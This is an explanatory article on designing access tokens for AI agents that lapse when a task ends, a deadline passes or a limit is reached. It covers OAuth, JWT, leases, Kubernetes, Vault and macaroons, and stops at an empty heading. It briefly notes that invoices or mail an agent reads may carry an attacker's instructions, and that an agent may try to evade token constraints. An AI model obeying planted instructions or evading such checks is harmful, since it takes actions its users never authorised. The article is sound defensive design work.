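# Access tokens for autonomous agents that expire when a task ends or a condition is met

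## Access tokens, and why a task does not fit their lifetime

An access token is a credential that a program presents to an online service to show what it may do there. It normally expires at a time the issuer chose in advance. This is reasonable for a program that needs access indefinitely, such as an app that displays somebody's calendar. But an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out work on someone's behalf, often needs access for only one job, and nobody knows in advance exactly when the job will end. Designers therefore want tokens that expire when a time limit is reached or an ending condition is met, whichever comes first. Ending conditions include the end of the task, a spent budget and a withdrawn approval. Any such design has to settle who detects the ending condition, how quickly every service that accepts the token is notified, and what continues afterwards.

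### How OAuth issues a token

The usual way to obtain an access token is OAuth, a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs photos from a user's account on a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, the user gives the printing service a password, which the service has to store and which opens far more of the account than the job needs. The user can revoke this access only by changing the password, which also locks out every other program that relied on it. With OAuth, the user logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and this server gives the printing service an access token, a separate credential with its own scope and lifetime. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), still a draft in September 2026, combines the later security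 updates into one text and removes features that turned out to be insecure. It keeps the roles and basic flow of the 2012 version.

Suppose an agent reconciles a company's invoices for one quarter. It compares each invoice with the bank statement and posts correcting entries to the ledger of an online accounting service. The user expects the job to take 20 minutes and sets a hard deadline of 4 hours. The agent may post at most 40 ledger entries of up to $500 each, for a total of up to $20,000. It must stop when the work is accepted or the user cancels, whichever comes first.

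OAuth has names for the four parties. The user is the resource owner, and the agent is the client. The accounting service is the resource server: it holds the ledger and checks the token on every request. The authorization server logs the user in, records what the user has permitted and issues tokens. It may belong to the accounting company or to someone else, and one authorization server can issue tokens for many resource servers. One pass through the flow looks like this:

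1. The agent sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier, the scope it wants (reading invoices and posting ledger entries) and an address to return to.
2. The authorization server logs the user in and asks for consent. The agent never sees the password.
3. If the user agrees, the authorization server records the permission and sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes for it.
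4. The agent sends the code directly to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
5. The authorization server checks the code and returns an access token, often with a refresh token beside it. In Hardt's sample response the access token lasts 3,600 seconds.
6. The agent attaches the access token to each request it makes to the accounting service, which checks the token and, if it is valid, carries out the request.

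The permission on record after step 3 is the grant. (The specifications also use "authorization grant" for the credential that the client hands over in step 4.)

Steps 1 to 5 happen once, while step 6 may happen hundreds of times. Hardt and colleagues present this as an advantage over older designs, in which every service had to evaluate the access policies on each call, using either its own copy of the policies or a central policy server. In OAuth, the authorization server evaluates the policies only when it creates an access token. If the token itself represents the permitted access, the resource server only has to validate the token. This reduces the work for each call, but it also causes the difficulty with tasks, because a decision made at 09:00 cannot take account of a cancellation at 09:05.

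### What the token contains

OAuth does not prescribe a format for access tokens. A common choice is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined as a compact way to pass claims between two parties. A claim is a named statement, such as an expiry time. In its signed form a JWT is one long string with three parts: a header that names the signing method, the claims, and the signature. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, later settled which claims an access token in this format must carry. After decoding, the claims of the invoice agent's token could look like this (with short names in place of the full web addresses that usually stand in iss and aud):

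```
{
  "iss": "auth.example",
  "sub": "user-5ba552",
  "aud": "ledger.example",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "scope": "invoices.read ledger.post",
  "iat": 1790845200,
  "exp": 1790848800,
  "jti": "dbe39bf3a3ba"
}
```

| Claim | What it records | What the accounting service does with it |
|---|---|---|
| iss | the authorization server that issued the token | compares it with the issuer it expects; the match must be exact |
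| sub | the user for whom the agent acts | works out whose data the request concerns |
| aud | the service for which the token is meant | rejects the token if its own identifier is missing |
| scope | the kinds of access that the token allows | refuses requests outside them |
| iat | the time of issue | can calculate the token's age |
| exp | the expiry time | rejects the token from that time on |
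| jti | an identifier unique to this token | can recognise a token it has seen before |

The client_id claim identifies the agent, and sub identifies the user. When a program acts for itself, with no user involved, sub identifies the program. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, and here they represent 09:00 and 10:00 on 1 October 2026. The profile sets no limit on the time between them. The example token in Bertocci's text runs from April to December 2021, about 245 days, though this is not a recommended lifetime.

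A resource server can check such a token locally, without contacting the authorization server. It confirms the token's type, issuer and audience, verifies the signature with keys that the authorization server publishes, and compares exp with its own clock. Jones and colleagues allow a small leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, because clocks disagree. If any check fails, the server returns an "invalid token" error. These checks do not take the task into account.

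Other authorization servers issue a random string that means nothing by itself, so the resource server must query the issuer to check whether the token is still active. This query, known as introspection, requires a network call but can return a current answer, whereas a local check relies on what was true when the token was issued. Bertocci observes that token formats for local checking are particularly common where different organisations run the two servers. An agent that works across many companies' services will often encounter this arrangement.

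Tokens also differ in who can use them. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, including someone who copies it from a log file. A sender-constrained token works only for a caller who proves possession of a particular secret key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines one way to do this for both access and refresh tokens. Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constraining in OAuth 2.1. Sender-constraining protects against theft, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a still-valid token after its task ends, because the agent still has the key.

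### Refresh tokens

A refresh token is a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. The agent never sends it to the accounting service. When an access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token without showing the user anything. The new access token has the same or a narrower scope, and the server may also issue a new refresh token.

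The authorization server decides how long this can go on. Hardt and colleagues mention a server that extends a refresh token as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that rule, an agent that uses its refresh token once a week could keep its access indefinitely. The server may also end the refresh token early, for instance because the user has withdrawn the application's access. Ending a token or grant before its time limit is called revocation.

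OAuth has no field that gives the client its refresh token's expiry time. Hardt and colleagues explain that the client could not do anything differently if it knew, since the only remedy is to start a new flow. That reasoning is less convincing for an agent with a four-hour job and a user who is about to leave the office, because the agent could ask for a new login before the user goes. Even with an expiry time, the agent could not be sure the token would last that long, because the server can revoke it at any time.

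### Two ways in which the lifetime goes wrong

Suppose the invoice agent receives a one-hour token at 09:00 and no refresh token. The task ends at 09:20, when the work is accepted. The accounting service will keep accepting the token until 10:00, or a few minutes later if it allows for clock differences. The excess lifetime is the time from the end of the task until no service accepts the token, in this case 40 minutes.

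During those 40 minutes, a retry loop left running can post an entry a second time, and a thief with a copy of a bearer token can post entries too. The agent may also still be reading documents that contain an attacker's instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that an inbox the agent is permitted to read may contain hostile instructions in its message bodies. An invoice could contain them too. The limits of 40 entries and $500 offer no protection here, because the scope "ledger.post" restricts neither the number of entries nor their amounts.

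Now suppose the bank statements arrive late and the work takes 90 minutes. At 10:00 the agent has posted 23 entries. Its next request fails with an "invalid token" error, leaving the ledger half corrected. To continue, the agent must start a new flow, and the user must be there to log in and consent.

The authorization server has to choose a token's lifetime, L, when the task starts, but the time the task needs, T, is known only when it ends. If L is greater than T, the token stays valid for L − T after the task ends. If L is less than T, the last T − L of the work has no valid token.

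| Lifetime from 09:00 | User cancels at 09:05 | Acceptance at 09:20 | Work needs until 10:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | valid 5 min too long | expires 10 min early | expires 80 min early |
| 1 hour | valid 55 min too long | valid 40 min too long | expires 30 min early |
| 4 hours | valid 3 h 55 min too long | valid 3 h 40 min too long | valid 2 h 30 min too long |

No lifetime in the table is right in every column. The 4-hour lifetime matches the user's deadline and never interrupts the work, but it leaves the longest excess in every case. It also conflicts with the purpose of short lifetimes, which according to Hardt and colleagues is to limit the damage from a leaked token. Lifetimes chosen for that purpose are not based on how long a reconciliation takes.

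A refresh token solves the problem of interruptions. With ten-minute access tokens and a refresh token, the agent could work until 10:30 without interrupting the user. But the OAuth refresh exchange doesn't check whether the task is still running. After acceptance at 09:20, the agent can keep renewing its access, even past the 13:00 deadline if the refresh token lasts that long. Short access tokens reduce this extra access time only if the authorization server refuses the next renewal, and to do so the server needs a way to determine that the task is over.

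### What is different about an agent

Conventional programs have the same mismatch. A nightly backup job also runs with no user present and may finish early or late. But its programmer has fixed the sequence of calls in advance, so an administrator can use past runs to choose a sensible scope and lifetime.

An agent chooses its steps at run time. Surapani and colleagues describe how planning steps, retrieved documents, tool output and model-generated arguments can all come between the original request and the eventual action. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. The assistant reads her calendar, checks the weather and compares parks, but it doesn't find out until Tuesday afternoon that it needs permission to book one. By then the consent screen shows only a request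 to book a park, which Alice may reasonably take for phishing. Nobody could have settled the permissions or the duration on Monday.

Agents also delegate work to other agents. The invoice agent might hand foreign-currency invoices to a second agent, which then needs its own token. If the tokens are sender-constrained, the second agent cannot use the first one's token because it has a different key. Chen and colleagues note that DPoP assumes a fairly stable client with a persistent key, so a system that creates short-lived helper agents must obtain a new token for each. When the task ends, several tokens then have to end with it, possibly at several companies. Tasks may also run for hours or days without supervision, so there may be nobody to answer a consent screen or notice that access remains after the work is finished.

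The document by Chen and colleagues is an individual draft, not an IETF standard, and it argues from scenarios without measuring how often these problems occur in practice. They don't claim that every agent needs access tied to a single task. In one scenario, a home hub turns on the lights and starts the coffee every weekday at seven, and they judge that refresh tokens suit this persistent permission well. For the picnic, they want every permission that belonged to the plan to end when Alice cancels it, while the assistant's other tasks continue. OAuth has no standard way to express this. Its standard revocation request names one token at a time, so an application that supports this today has to keep its own record of which tokens belong to which task.

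## Ending at whichever limit comes first

The invoice agent's access should stop at whichever comes first: the 13:00 deadline, acceptance of the work, cancellation, the fortieth ledger entry or the $20,000 total.

### The validity rule

A resource server should accept a token at time t only if the token passes the usual checks of signature, issuer, audience and scope, and every condition below is true.

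```
valid(t) =  not revoked(t)
       and  t < exp
       and  uses_left(t) > 0
       and  task_state(t) is a permitted state
       and  C1(t) and C2(t) and ... and Cn(t)
```

C1 to Cn stand for any further conditions attached to the grant. Some lines, once false, stay false for good. Each of those has an ending time, which is infinite if the event never happens, and the token's life ends at the earliest of them:

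```
end = min(exp, t_revoked, t_uses, t_task, t_1, ..., t_k)
```

Here t_1 to t_k are the ending times of those further conditions that cannot become true again. Suppose the invoice agent has a 4-hour token, the user accepts the work at 09:20, and nothing else intervenes. Then exp is 13:00, t_task is 09:20 and the other times are infinite, so the token's life ends at 09:20. If the work were still going at 13:00, the deadline would end the token's life. The time limit is worth keeping even when a task signal exists, because the signal may never arrive if the agent crashes or the message gets lost.

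A limit may apply to only part of what a token allows. If the agent posts its fortieth entry at 09:17, its permission to post should end, but it may still need to read invoices to write up the results. The designer then has to take the minimum separately for each permission. (Enforcing the count across several servers also requires a shared counter.)

The further conditions matter because a permission can become inappropriate while the task is still running. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work proceeds, because the user has changed the instructions, a record has become more sensitive or something has corrupted the agent's context. Suppose the company marks one supplier's invoices as confidential at 09:10. The agent should then stop reading them, even though the invoice task is still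 active and the token is hours from expiry. Surapani and colleagues want a check to consider when the user gave approval, when the system last consulted its policy and how many steps the agent has taken. A call that was fine as the first step may be wrong as the fiftieth, after several delegations. They also list events that should trigger revocation, including the removal of a tool, a change of model or prompt, and an unusual pattern of calls.

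Their case rests on a narrative review of 89 sources, and they did not measure how often decay causes harm. They also warn that too many requests to renew approval tire users, who then give broad "remember my approval" grants. Adding conditions that only a person can confirm may therefore weaken control.

### Pauses and unknown states

If the user pauses the invoice task at 09:08 to query a payment and resumes it at 09:15, the accounting service should refuse the token for those seven minutes and accept it again afterwards. A pause makes valid(t) false without setting an end. It doesn't extend exp, so if the pause lasts past exp, the agent needs a new token, which the authorization server can issue from the suspended grant without asking for consent again.

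Acceptance and cancellation are different because they lead to terminal states. If the user reopens the job a week later, the authorization server should record a new grant. Otherwise, any old copy of the token that has not reached its exp, including one left in a log file or with a helper agent, would start working again.

| Event | Can access resume? | What the service should do |
|---|---|---|
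| User pauses the task | yes, when the task resumes | refuse requests in the meantime |
| Office hours end, if the grant requires them | yes, the next morning, if exp allows | refuse requests in the meantime |
| Agent posts its fortieth entry | no, for posting | refuse further postings, still allow reading |
| User accepts or cancels the work | no | refuse everything from then on |
| Service cannot find out the task's state | yes, once it gets an answer | refuse this request and leave the grant alone |

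A service has to refuse a request when it cannot determine the task's state. If the accounting service accepted requests whenever it could not reach the system that tracks the task, a network fault would extend the token's life, and so could an attacker who blocked the query. The drawback is that an outage of the tracking system stops every agent that depends on it.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, apply similar reasoning to shutdown. They ask whether authority can still cause any new effect after an operator withdraws it. Their protocol has three possible results: it can't, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. Missing or conflicting evidence always gives the third result, and waiting longer does not turn it into a success. So when a connection is lost, the service should not assume that the task is active, and the operator should not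 assume that everything has stopped.

### Measuring excess lifetime

If every service checked all of a token's limits using current information, no token would work past the first limit it reached. In practice, many services check only the expiry time (`exp`), so a 4-hour token issued for a 20-minute task remains usable at those services for 220 minutes after the task ends.

Now suppose the authorization server issues 5-minute access tokens and renews them only while the task is active. When the task ends, the agent's newest token remains valid for at most 5 minutes. If the task is equally likely to end at any point in the token's life, the average is 2.5 minutes, a reduction by a factor of 88.

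These figures depend on several assumptions. The agent renews each token exactly when the old one expires, the authorization server learns at once that the task is over, and all clocks agree. Relaxing each assumption separately gives the following results:

| Arrangement | Longest excess | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| One 4-hour token, 20-minute task | 220 min | 220 min |
| 5-minute tokens, renewed at expiry | 5 min | 2.5 min |
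| The same, but renewed after 4 minutes to avoid gaps | 5 min | 3 min |
| Renewed at expiry, but the server learns of the end 1 minute late | 6 min | 3.5 min |
| Renewed at expiry, but the service allows 2 minutes for clock differences | 7 min | 4.5 min |

In general, a token with lifetime L that the agent renews every a minutes leaves an average excess of L − a/2. Any clock allowance or delay in reporting the end adds to this. The averages apply when the task's end has no fixed relation to the renewals, which is not the case in the invoice example. The first token there starts at 09:00, so a renewal is due at exactly 09:20, when the user accepts the work. If the renewal request arrives just before the acceptance, the excess is the full 5 minutes, and if it arrives just after, there is none.

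Tokens with shorter lifetimes must be renewed more often. The 20-minute task uses four tokens instead of one, and a task that ran for the full 4 hours would use 48.

A token's lifetime in minutes can understate the exposure, because software works quickly. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports an analysis by Parakhin, who found that the number of unauthorized operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes two calls per second could make 26,400 calls in 220 minutes, but only 300 in 2.5 minutes. Parakhin proposes checking authorization again after a fixed number of operations, n, which limits unauthorized operations to n at any speed. The reported improvement is 120-fold, though the factor depends on the assumed speed, lifetime and n.

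*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* therefore concludes that services should check authorization at each access and use count-based limits on validity, instead of checking once when the work starts. A check at each access can fail partway through a job, which may then need a partial rollback. Services could instead check only before returning the results, which prevents an unauthorized handover of data but may waste the computing already done. For the invoice agent, this check would come too late because the entries would already be in the ledger.

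The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 illustrate the risk of long-lived grants. Drift was a website chat product owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, and many customers had used OAuth to connect it to their Salesforce accounts, which held their customer records. Attackers stole Drift's tokens and used them between about 8 and 18 August to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The copied data included credentials for other systems. Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, reported finding 104 of its own API tokens in the data and replaced them all.

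A task-based ending would not have solved this case by itself, because a chat integration runs continuously and has no final task after which its access should stop. But the same kind of standing grant is also common for short jobs. A company that connects an agent to its customer records for an afternoon's clean-up, then forgets to disconnect it, runs the same risk with no benefit from the continued access.

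### Leases, tasks and ongoing checks

Researchers had worked out most parts of the rule before OAuth existed. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease gives its holder specified rights for a limited time. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, it can read its own copy without contacting the server, because the server won't change the file without the holder's approval. In their example, a workstation with a 10-second lease on a program can run it again 5 seconds later without contacting the server, but after the 10 seconds it has to check with the server. If somebody installs a new version before the lease expires, the server asks every leaseholder to approve the change. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to expire before making the change.

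A lease lets the server conclude that a right has ended without hearing from the holder. The expiry time in an access token works the same way. Gray and Cheriton note that a workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that the server considers expired. Similarly, a resource server with a slow clock may accept an expired token. Leaseholders cooperate when the server wants to end a lease early, but a thief with a stolen token does not.

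Gray and Cheriton also calculated how short a lease can sensibly be. With a lease of zero length, the workstation must contact the server before every read. In their model, a lease of t seconds reduces this traffic to a fraction 1/(1 + Rt) for files that only one workstation uses, where R is the number of reads per second. They measured an R of 0.864, so a 10-second lease leaves 1/9.64, or about 10%. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases gained little. The measurements came from a single client recompiling a program, so they don't justify a 10-second lease for agents. But the formula also applies to a resource server that queries the authorization server and reuses each answer for t seconds, if requests arrive at random, as the model assumes. For busy agents, even a short t would eliminate most of the queries.

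The lease still expired at a set time, but Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, tied permissions to the progress of a task. They started from signed paper forms, such as a sales order on which a clerk's signature permits certain actions for a limited time. They argued that in computer systems without such a link, permissions are turned on too early or too late and probably stay on long after the task has ended. An administrator cannot prevent this by hand, because that would require tracking the progress of every running task.

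In their model, each authorization belongs to one task and has its own permissions. The system counts how many times each permission is used and switches it off when it reaches its limit. A valid authorization can be put on hold, which makes its permissions inactive until someone reinstates it. It becomes invalid when someone revokes it or after its last permitted use, and the system then deletes it. Surapani and colleagues propose similar states for an agent's identity but keep the record of a retired agent, so that investigators can still establish what it did.

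Thomas and Sandhu also considered authorizations made of several parts, such as a bank transfer that needs permission to withdraw from one account and deposit into another. The designer names the critical parts, and the whole authorization becomes invalid as soon as any of them does. This applies the minimum rule to a group. If the invoice agent hands foreign-currency invoices to a helper, the designer has to decide whether the helper's authorization is critical. If it is, the main agent must also stop when that authorization becomes invalid. Thomas and Sandhu's model is conceptual, and they left the details of enforcement to later work.

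Traditional access control decides before access begins and then lets it continue. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) added checks during access, which run continuously or at intervals and can end it. Suppose the invoice agent begins a 30-minute export of ledger data at 09:15 and its task ends at 09:20. If the accounting service checks access only at the start, the export continues after the task has ended.

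Their model distinguishes three kinds of requirement:

- Authorizations depend on attributes of the user and the data, such as a role or a remaining balance.
- Obligations are things the user must do, such as keeping an advertisement open.
- Conditions concern the surroundings, such as business hours or whether the system is under attack.

Attributes can change through use. If a customer pays for access by the minute from a prepaid balance, the system has to update and check the balance during the session, because updating it only at the end would let the customer overspend. An agent with a spending limit could overspend in the same way.

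Park and Sandhu noted in 2004 that systems rarely implemented ongoing authorization. Their model leaves out implementation, including how a service gets trustworthy and timely values for the attributes it checks. Getting those values is a large part of the difficulty for agents, because the accounting service that must apply the rule often has no record of the task.

### Credentials that already end with a job

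Some widely used systems already combine a time limit with an event. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as building and testing software whenever a programmer changes the code. GitHub creates a new token for each job and limits it to the repository that contains the job's workflow. The token expires when the job finishes or when it reaches its maximum lifetime. On GitHub's own machines, that maximum is 6 hours, which is also the longest a job may run.

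Jobs that run on a customer's own machines can last up to 5 days, but GitHub can refresh the token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, the documentation recommends a personal access token or another method of authentication. A personal access token does not expire when the job ends, so a customer who uses one loses task-based expiry for the longest jobs.

Kubernetes runs software across many machines in units called pods, and a program in a pod can receive a token tied to that pod. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* also describes tokens tied to a node (one of the machines) or to a Secret (a stored item of confidential data). An administrator can revoke a token tied to a Secret by deleting the Secret.

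Kubernetes can tie a token to an object, such as a pod, by writing the object's name and unique identifier into the signed token. When a program presents the token, the cluster's API server checks whether the object still exists and has the same identifier. An old pod's token therefore stays invalid even if a new pod has the same name. If the object is still being deleted, Kubernetes rejects the token starting 60 seconds after the recorded deletion time. The token also expires, by default one hour after issue according to the guide *Kubernetes service account tokens*. Without the tie to the pod, a token could remain valid for up to that hour after its pod was gone.

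The API server can check whether the pod still exists, but an outside service that verifies only the signature and exp will not detect the deletion. To detect it, the service has to send the token to Kubernetes for review. *KEP-1205*, the Kubernetes design document for these tokens, makes a token valid only while the object it is bound to exists. A pod that has finished its work still exists until a person or cleanup process deletes it, so finishing the work does not by itself invalidate the token.

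Vault, HashiCorp's server for storing and issuing secrets, can create a database password when a program requests one and attach what it calls a lease. The program can renew the lease up to a maximum, and an administrator can revoke it early. When the lease ends, Vault removes the password from the database. A Vault token can also have a maximum number of uses. When the token expires, runs out of uses or is revoked, Vault also revokes the leases that the program obtained with it. Vault doesn't detect when a task is complete, so the software that manages the task has to request the revocation.

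A token is easier to tie to a GitHub job than to most agent tasks. The job runs commands a programmer wrote in advance, and it ends when the last command finishes, a command fails or the time runs out. GitHub manages the job and issues the token, so it knows directly when the job ends.

The invoice task ends when a person accepts the work. The agent may become inactive at 09:18 because it has finished, is waiting for an answer or has wrongly determined that the task is done. Its process may also exit while a helper is still working on the foreign-currency invoices. Zhu and Wang note that queued messages, scheduled jobs and delegated credentials can all outlive the process that created them. Conversely, one agent process may run for weeks and serve hundreds of tasks. A company could give each task its own pod and have the token expire when the pod is deleted, but someone would still have to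 decide when to delete it.

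## Conditions written into the token

A Kubernetes token contains the name of the pod it belongs to, and the API server checks whether that pod still exists. An issuer can write many other conditions into a signed token as claims, such as a maximum amount, a range of dates or the name of a task. A condition only has an effect if the resource server can check it, and what the server needs for the check depends on the condition.

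### What the server needs to know

Some conditions depend on facts that the issuer fixed when it created the token, such as the deadline and the audience. Others depend on the request, such as the amount of a ledger entry or the date of the invoice the agent wants to read. For these, the limit is in the token, and the value to compare with it is in the request or the record the request points to. The remaining conditions depend on facts that change elsewhere after the issuer signs the token.

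| Condition on the invoice agent | What the accounting service needs besides the token | What the token can do |
|---|---|---|
| use before 13:00 | its own clock | settle it |
| use only at this service | its own identifier | settle it |
| no entry above $500 | the request | settle it |
| only invoices from July to September 2026 | the request and the invoice | settle it |
| at most 40 entries and $20,000 in total | a running count and total | state the limit |
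| the task is still active | the task's current state | name the task |
| nobody has withdrawn the approval | the current state of the approval | name the approval |

A signed token cannot settle the last three conditions, because any later change to its contents would invalidate the signature. A claim such as "task_state": "active" would still read "active" after the user had accepted the work. The issuer can only write the task's identifier and leave the server to find out its state. (Some proposals from 2026 define a standard place for such a reference, under names such as lifecycle_binding and mission.)

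The accounting service can check the running total more easily than the task's state, because it posts the entries itself and can count them. It has no record of the user accepting the work in another program.

### Rich Authorization Requests

The scope "ledger.post" in the invoice agent's token has no room for an amount or a date. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, defined a more detailed alternative, which is now a proposed standard of the IETF. It adds a parameter called authorization_details, a list of objects that each describe one kind of access. Every object must have a type, which determines the other fields it may contain. For the invoice agent the list could look like this:

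```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "invoice_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "dated_from": "2026-07-01",
    "dated_to": "2026-09-30"
  },
  {
    "type": "ledger_entry",
    "actions": ["post"],
    "currency": "USD",
    "max_amount": "500.00",
    "max_entries": 40,
    "max_total": "20000.00",
    "task": "recon-2026-q3"
  }
]
```

The standard defines "actions" and a few other common fields, including "locations" and "datatypes". The accounting company would have to define the rest. The example uses two objects because a single object permits every combination of the values in its common fields. If one object listed the actions "read" and "post" and the data types "invoices" and "entries", the agent could create invoices as well as read them.

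The details reach the accounting service in six steps:

1. The agent includes the list in its authorization request. This request normally passes through the user's browser, where the user could alter it. An agent that needs to prevent this has to sign the request or send the details directly to the authorization server.
2. The authorization server compares each object with the definition of its type. It must refuse the request if it finds an unknown type, an unknown field, an invalid value or a missing required field.
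3. It shows the user what the agent wants. During consent it may add data, such as the accounts the user selects or an expiry.
4. If the user agrees, it stores the details with the grant.
5. It issues the access token and tells the agent which details it granted. For a signed JWT, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend copying the details into the token as a claim, leaving out those meant for other services. The authorization server can also supply them when a resource server introspects the token.
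6. The accounting service compares each request with the details.

With this token, the accounting service can refuse an entry of $501 or an invoice from June without consulting any other source. To enforce "max_entries" and "max_total", it also needs a record of earlier entries. The "task" field only names the task, so the service can't tell from it whether the task has ended.

The agent can also ask for a token with fewer rights than the grant allows. After its fortieth entry, for example, it could request a token with only the first object. The authorization server must decide whether the new request is narrower, and the standard has no general method for this. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another, so the server has to know the rules for each type.

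### The Agent Authorization Profile

Rich Authorization Requests leave most field names to each service. Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, proposes a common set of claims for agents. This is an individual draft from February 2026, and that version expired in August. It requires three claims in every token:

```
"agent": {
  "id": "invoice-agent",
  "type": "llm-autonomous",
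  "operator": "org:example-company"
},
"task": {
  "id": "recon-2026-q3",
  "purpose": "invoice_reconciliation"
},
"capabilities": [
  { "action": "invoices.read" },
  {
    "action": "ledger.post",
    "constraints": {
      "allowed_methods": ["POST"],
      "max_requests_per_hour": 40
    }
  }
]
```

The "capabilities" claim lists the permitted actions, and each action can have constraints, all of which must hold. Optional claims cover human approval, delegation, the network or time of use, and logging. Cruz expects most agents to obtain these tokens in their own name, without a user login, so the person who started the task may appear only in an optional field of "task".

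The resource server has to enforce the constraints because the agent may try to evade them. Some it can enforce alone:

| Claim or constraint | What the server compares it with | Outside state |
|---|---|---|
| exp, time_window, task.expires_at | its own clock | none |
| agent.id | its own list of accepted agents | none |
| action, allowed_methods, max_request_size | the request | none |
| data_classification_max | the label on the requested record | none, if the service labels its records |
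| max_requests_per_hour | earlier requests with the same token | a counter, shared if several machines serve requests |
| requires_human_approval_for | a person's decision | an approval system, which the draft leaves undefined |
| task.id | the task's current state | a query to whoever tracks the task |

The optional "task.expires_at" is a second deadline, so it cannot be used to signal that the user accepted the work early. The hourly limit also differs from the user's limit of 40 entries because its count resets on the hour. An hourly limit of 40 would allow 160 entries in the four hours to 13:00.

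Even deadlines can be inexact. Cruz recommends tokens that last five minutes for high-risk write operations, but servers may tolerate clock differences of up to five minutes, so a token could work for twice its stated lifetime.

Long lists of constraints can also make a token too large to send, because it travels in a request header and many web servers reject headers above 8 kilobytes. When a token would list more than ten capabilities, Cruz recommends introspection or a short reference in place of the full token. Neither option allows a purely local check.

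### Macaroons

In both these designs, the authorization server writes the conditions. To give a helper a narrower token, the invoice agent has to request one from that server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holder can add conditions without contacting anyone. It calls the token a macaroon and each condition a caveat.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short value. Anyone with the key can recompute the value from the message, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the key or work out the key from the value. The service that creates the macaroon applies HMAC to an identifier, using a root key that only it knows. It then applies HMAC to each caveat in turn, using the previous result as the key. The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last result, which serves as its signature.

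A holder can add a caveat by using the macaroon's current signature as the key for the next one. Removing a caveat would require an earlier signature, which the macaroon does not contain. The service checks a macaroon by recomputing the chain of signatures from its root key and then testing every caveat against the request.

A chain for the invoice agent's helper could run as follows. The macaroon covers only posting, and a separate one would cover reading.

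```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)                        accounting service
s1 = HMAC(s0, "time < 13:00")                    accounting service
s2 = HMAC(s1, "action = post")                   accounting service
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 500 USD")               accounting service
s4 = HMAC(s3, [task tracker: task is active])    task tracker
s5 = HMAC(s4, "invoice currency in {EUR, GBP}")  main agent
s6 = HMAC(s5, "amount <= 200 USD")               main agent
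s7 = HMAC(s6, "time < 09:30")                    main agent
```

The accounting service gives the macaroon ending in s3 to the company's task tracker. The tracker adds a caveat and passes the macaroon to the main agent, which adds three more and gives the helper the seven caveats and s7. When two caveats limit the same thing, both must hold, so the helper's deadline is 09:30 and its limit is $200. Madden (2024) applies the same rule to expiry in slides on using macaroons with OAuth, so introspection reports the earliest time in the chain. Under this minimum rule, each holder can lower the minimum by adding a caveat.

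The tracker's caveat is a third-party caveat. It requires a separate proof, from a service other than the one receiving the request, that a condition holds. The proof is itself a macaroon, and Birgisson and colleagues call it a discharge. The process works like this:

1. The tracker chooses a new secret, r, and puts two encrypted messages in the caveat. One contains r, encrypted under s3, which the accounting service can recompute. The other contains r and the condition "recon-2026-q3 is active", encrypted under the tracker's own key.
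2. The helper sends the second message to the tracker.
3. The tracker decrypts it and looks up the task. If the task is active, it uses r as the root key for a discharge and adds a time limit, here one minute.
4. The helper cryptographically binds the discharge to its own macaroon, so that another service receiving it cannot reuse it, and sends both to the accounting service.
5. The accounting service decrypts r, verifies the discharge with it and checks the time limit.

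The accounting service never contacts the tracker. Suppose the user accepts the work at 09:20, and every invoice below is in euros:

| Helper's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12, $180, discharge from 09:12 | accepted | every caveat holds |
| 09:12, $350 | refused | above the helper's $200 limit, though within the original $500 |
| 09:12, $350, with the $200 caveat deleted | refused | the helper does not have s5, so it cannot compute a valid signature |
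| 09:20:30, $180, discharge from 09:19:50 | accepted | the discharge lasts until 09:20:50 |
| 09:21, $180 | refused | the old discharge has expired and the tracker issues no more |

A third-party caveat makes the token depend on a discharge, which is a recent statement, with its own expiry, about a fact that changes elsewhere. The token can outlast the task by at most the life of one discharge, plus any clock differences and any delay before the tracker records that the task is over. Birgisson and colleagues designed discharges to take little enough work to issue that each can last only minutes or seconds. If the tracker is offline, the helper gets no discharge and has to stop.

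A significant drawback, which Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge, is that only the service that created a macaroon can check it, because the check requires the root key. A second company would need that key to check the accounting service's macaroons, and could then also forge them. An agent that works with ten companies would need macaroons from each. Madden adds that macaroons have no formal standard and that the most common implementation is not widely liked.

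### Narrowing a token with public keys

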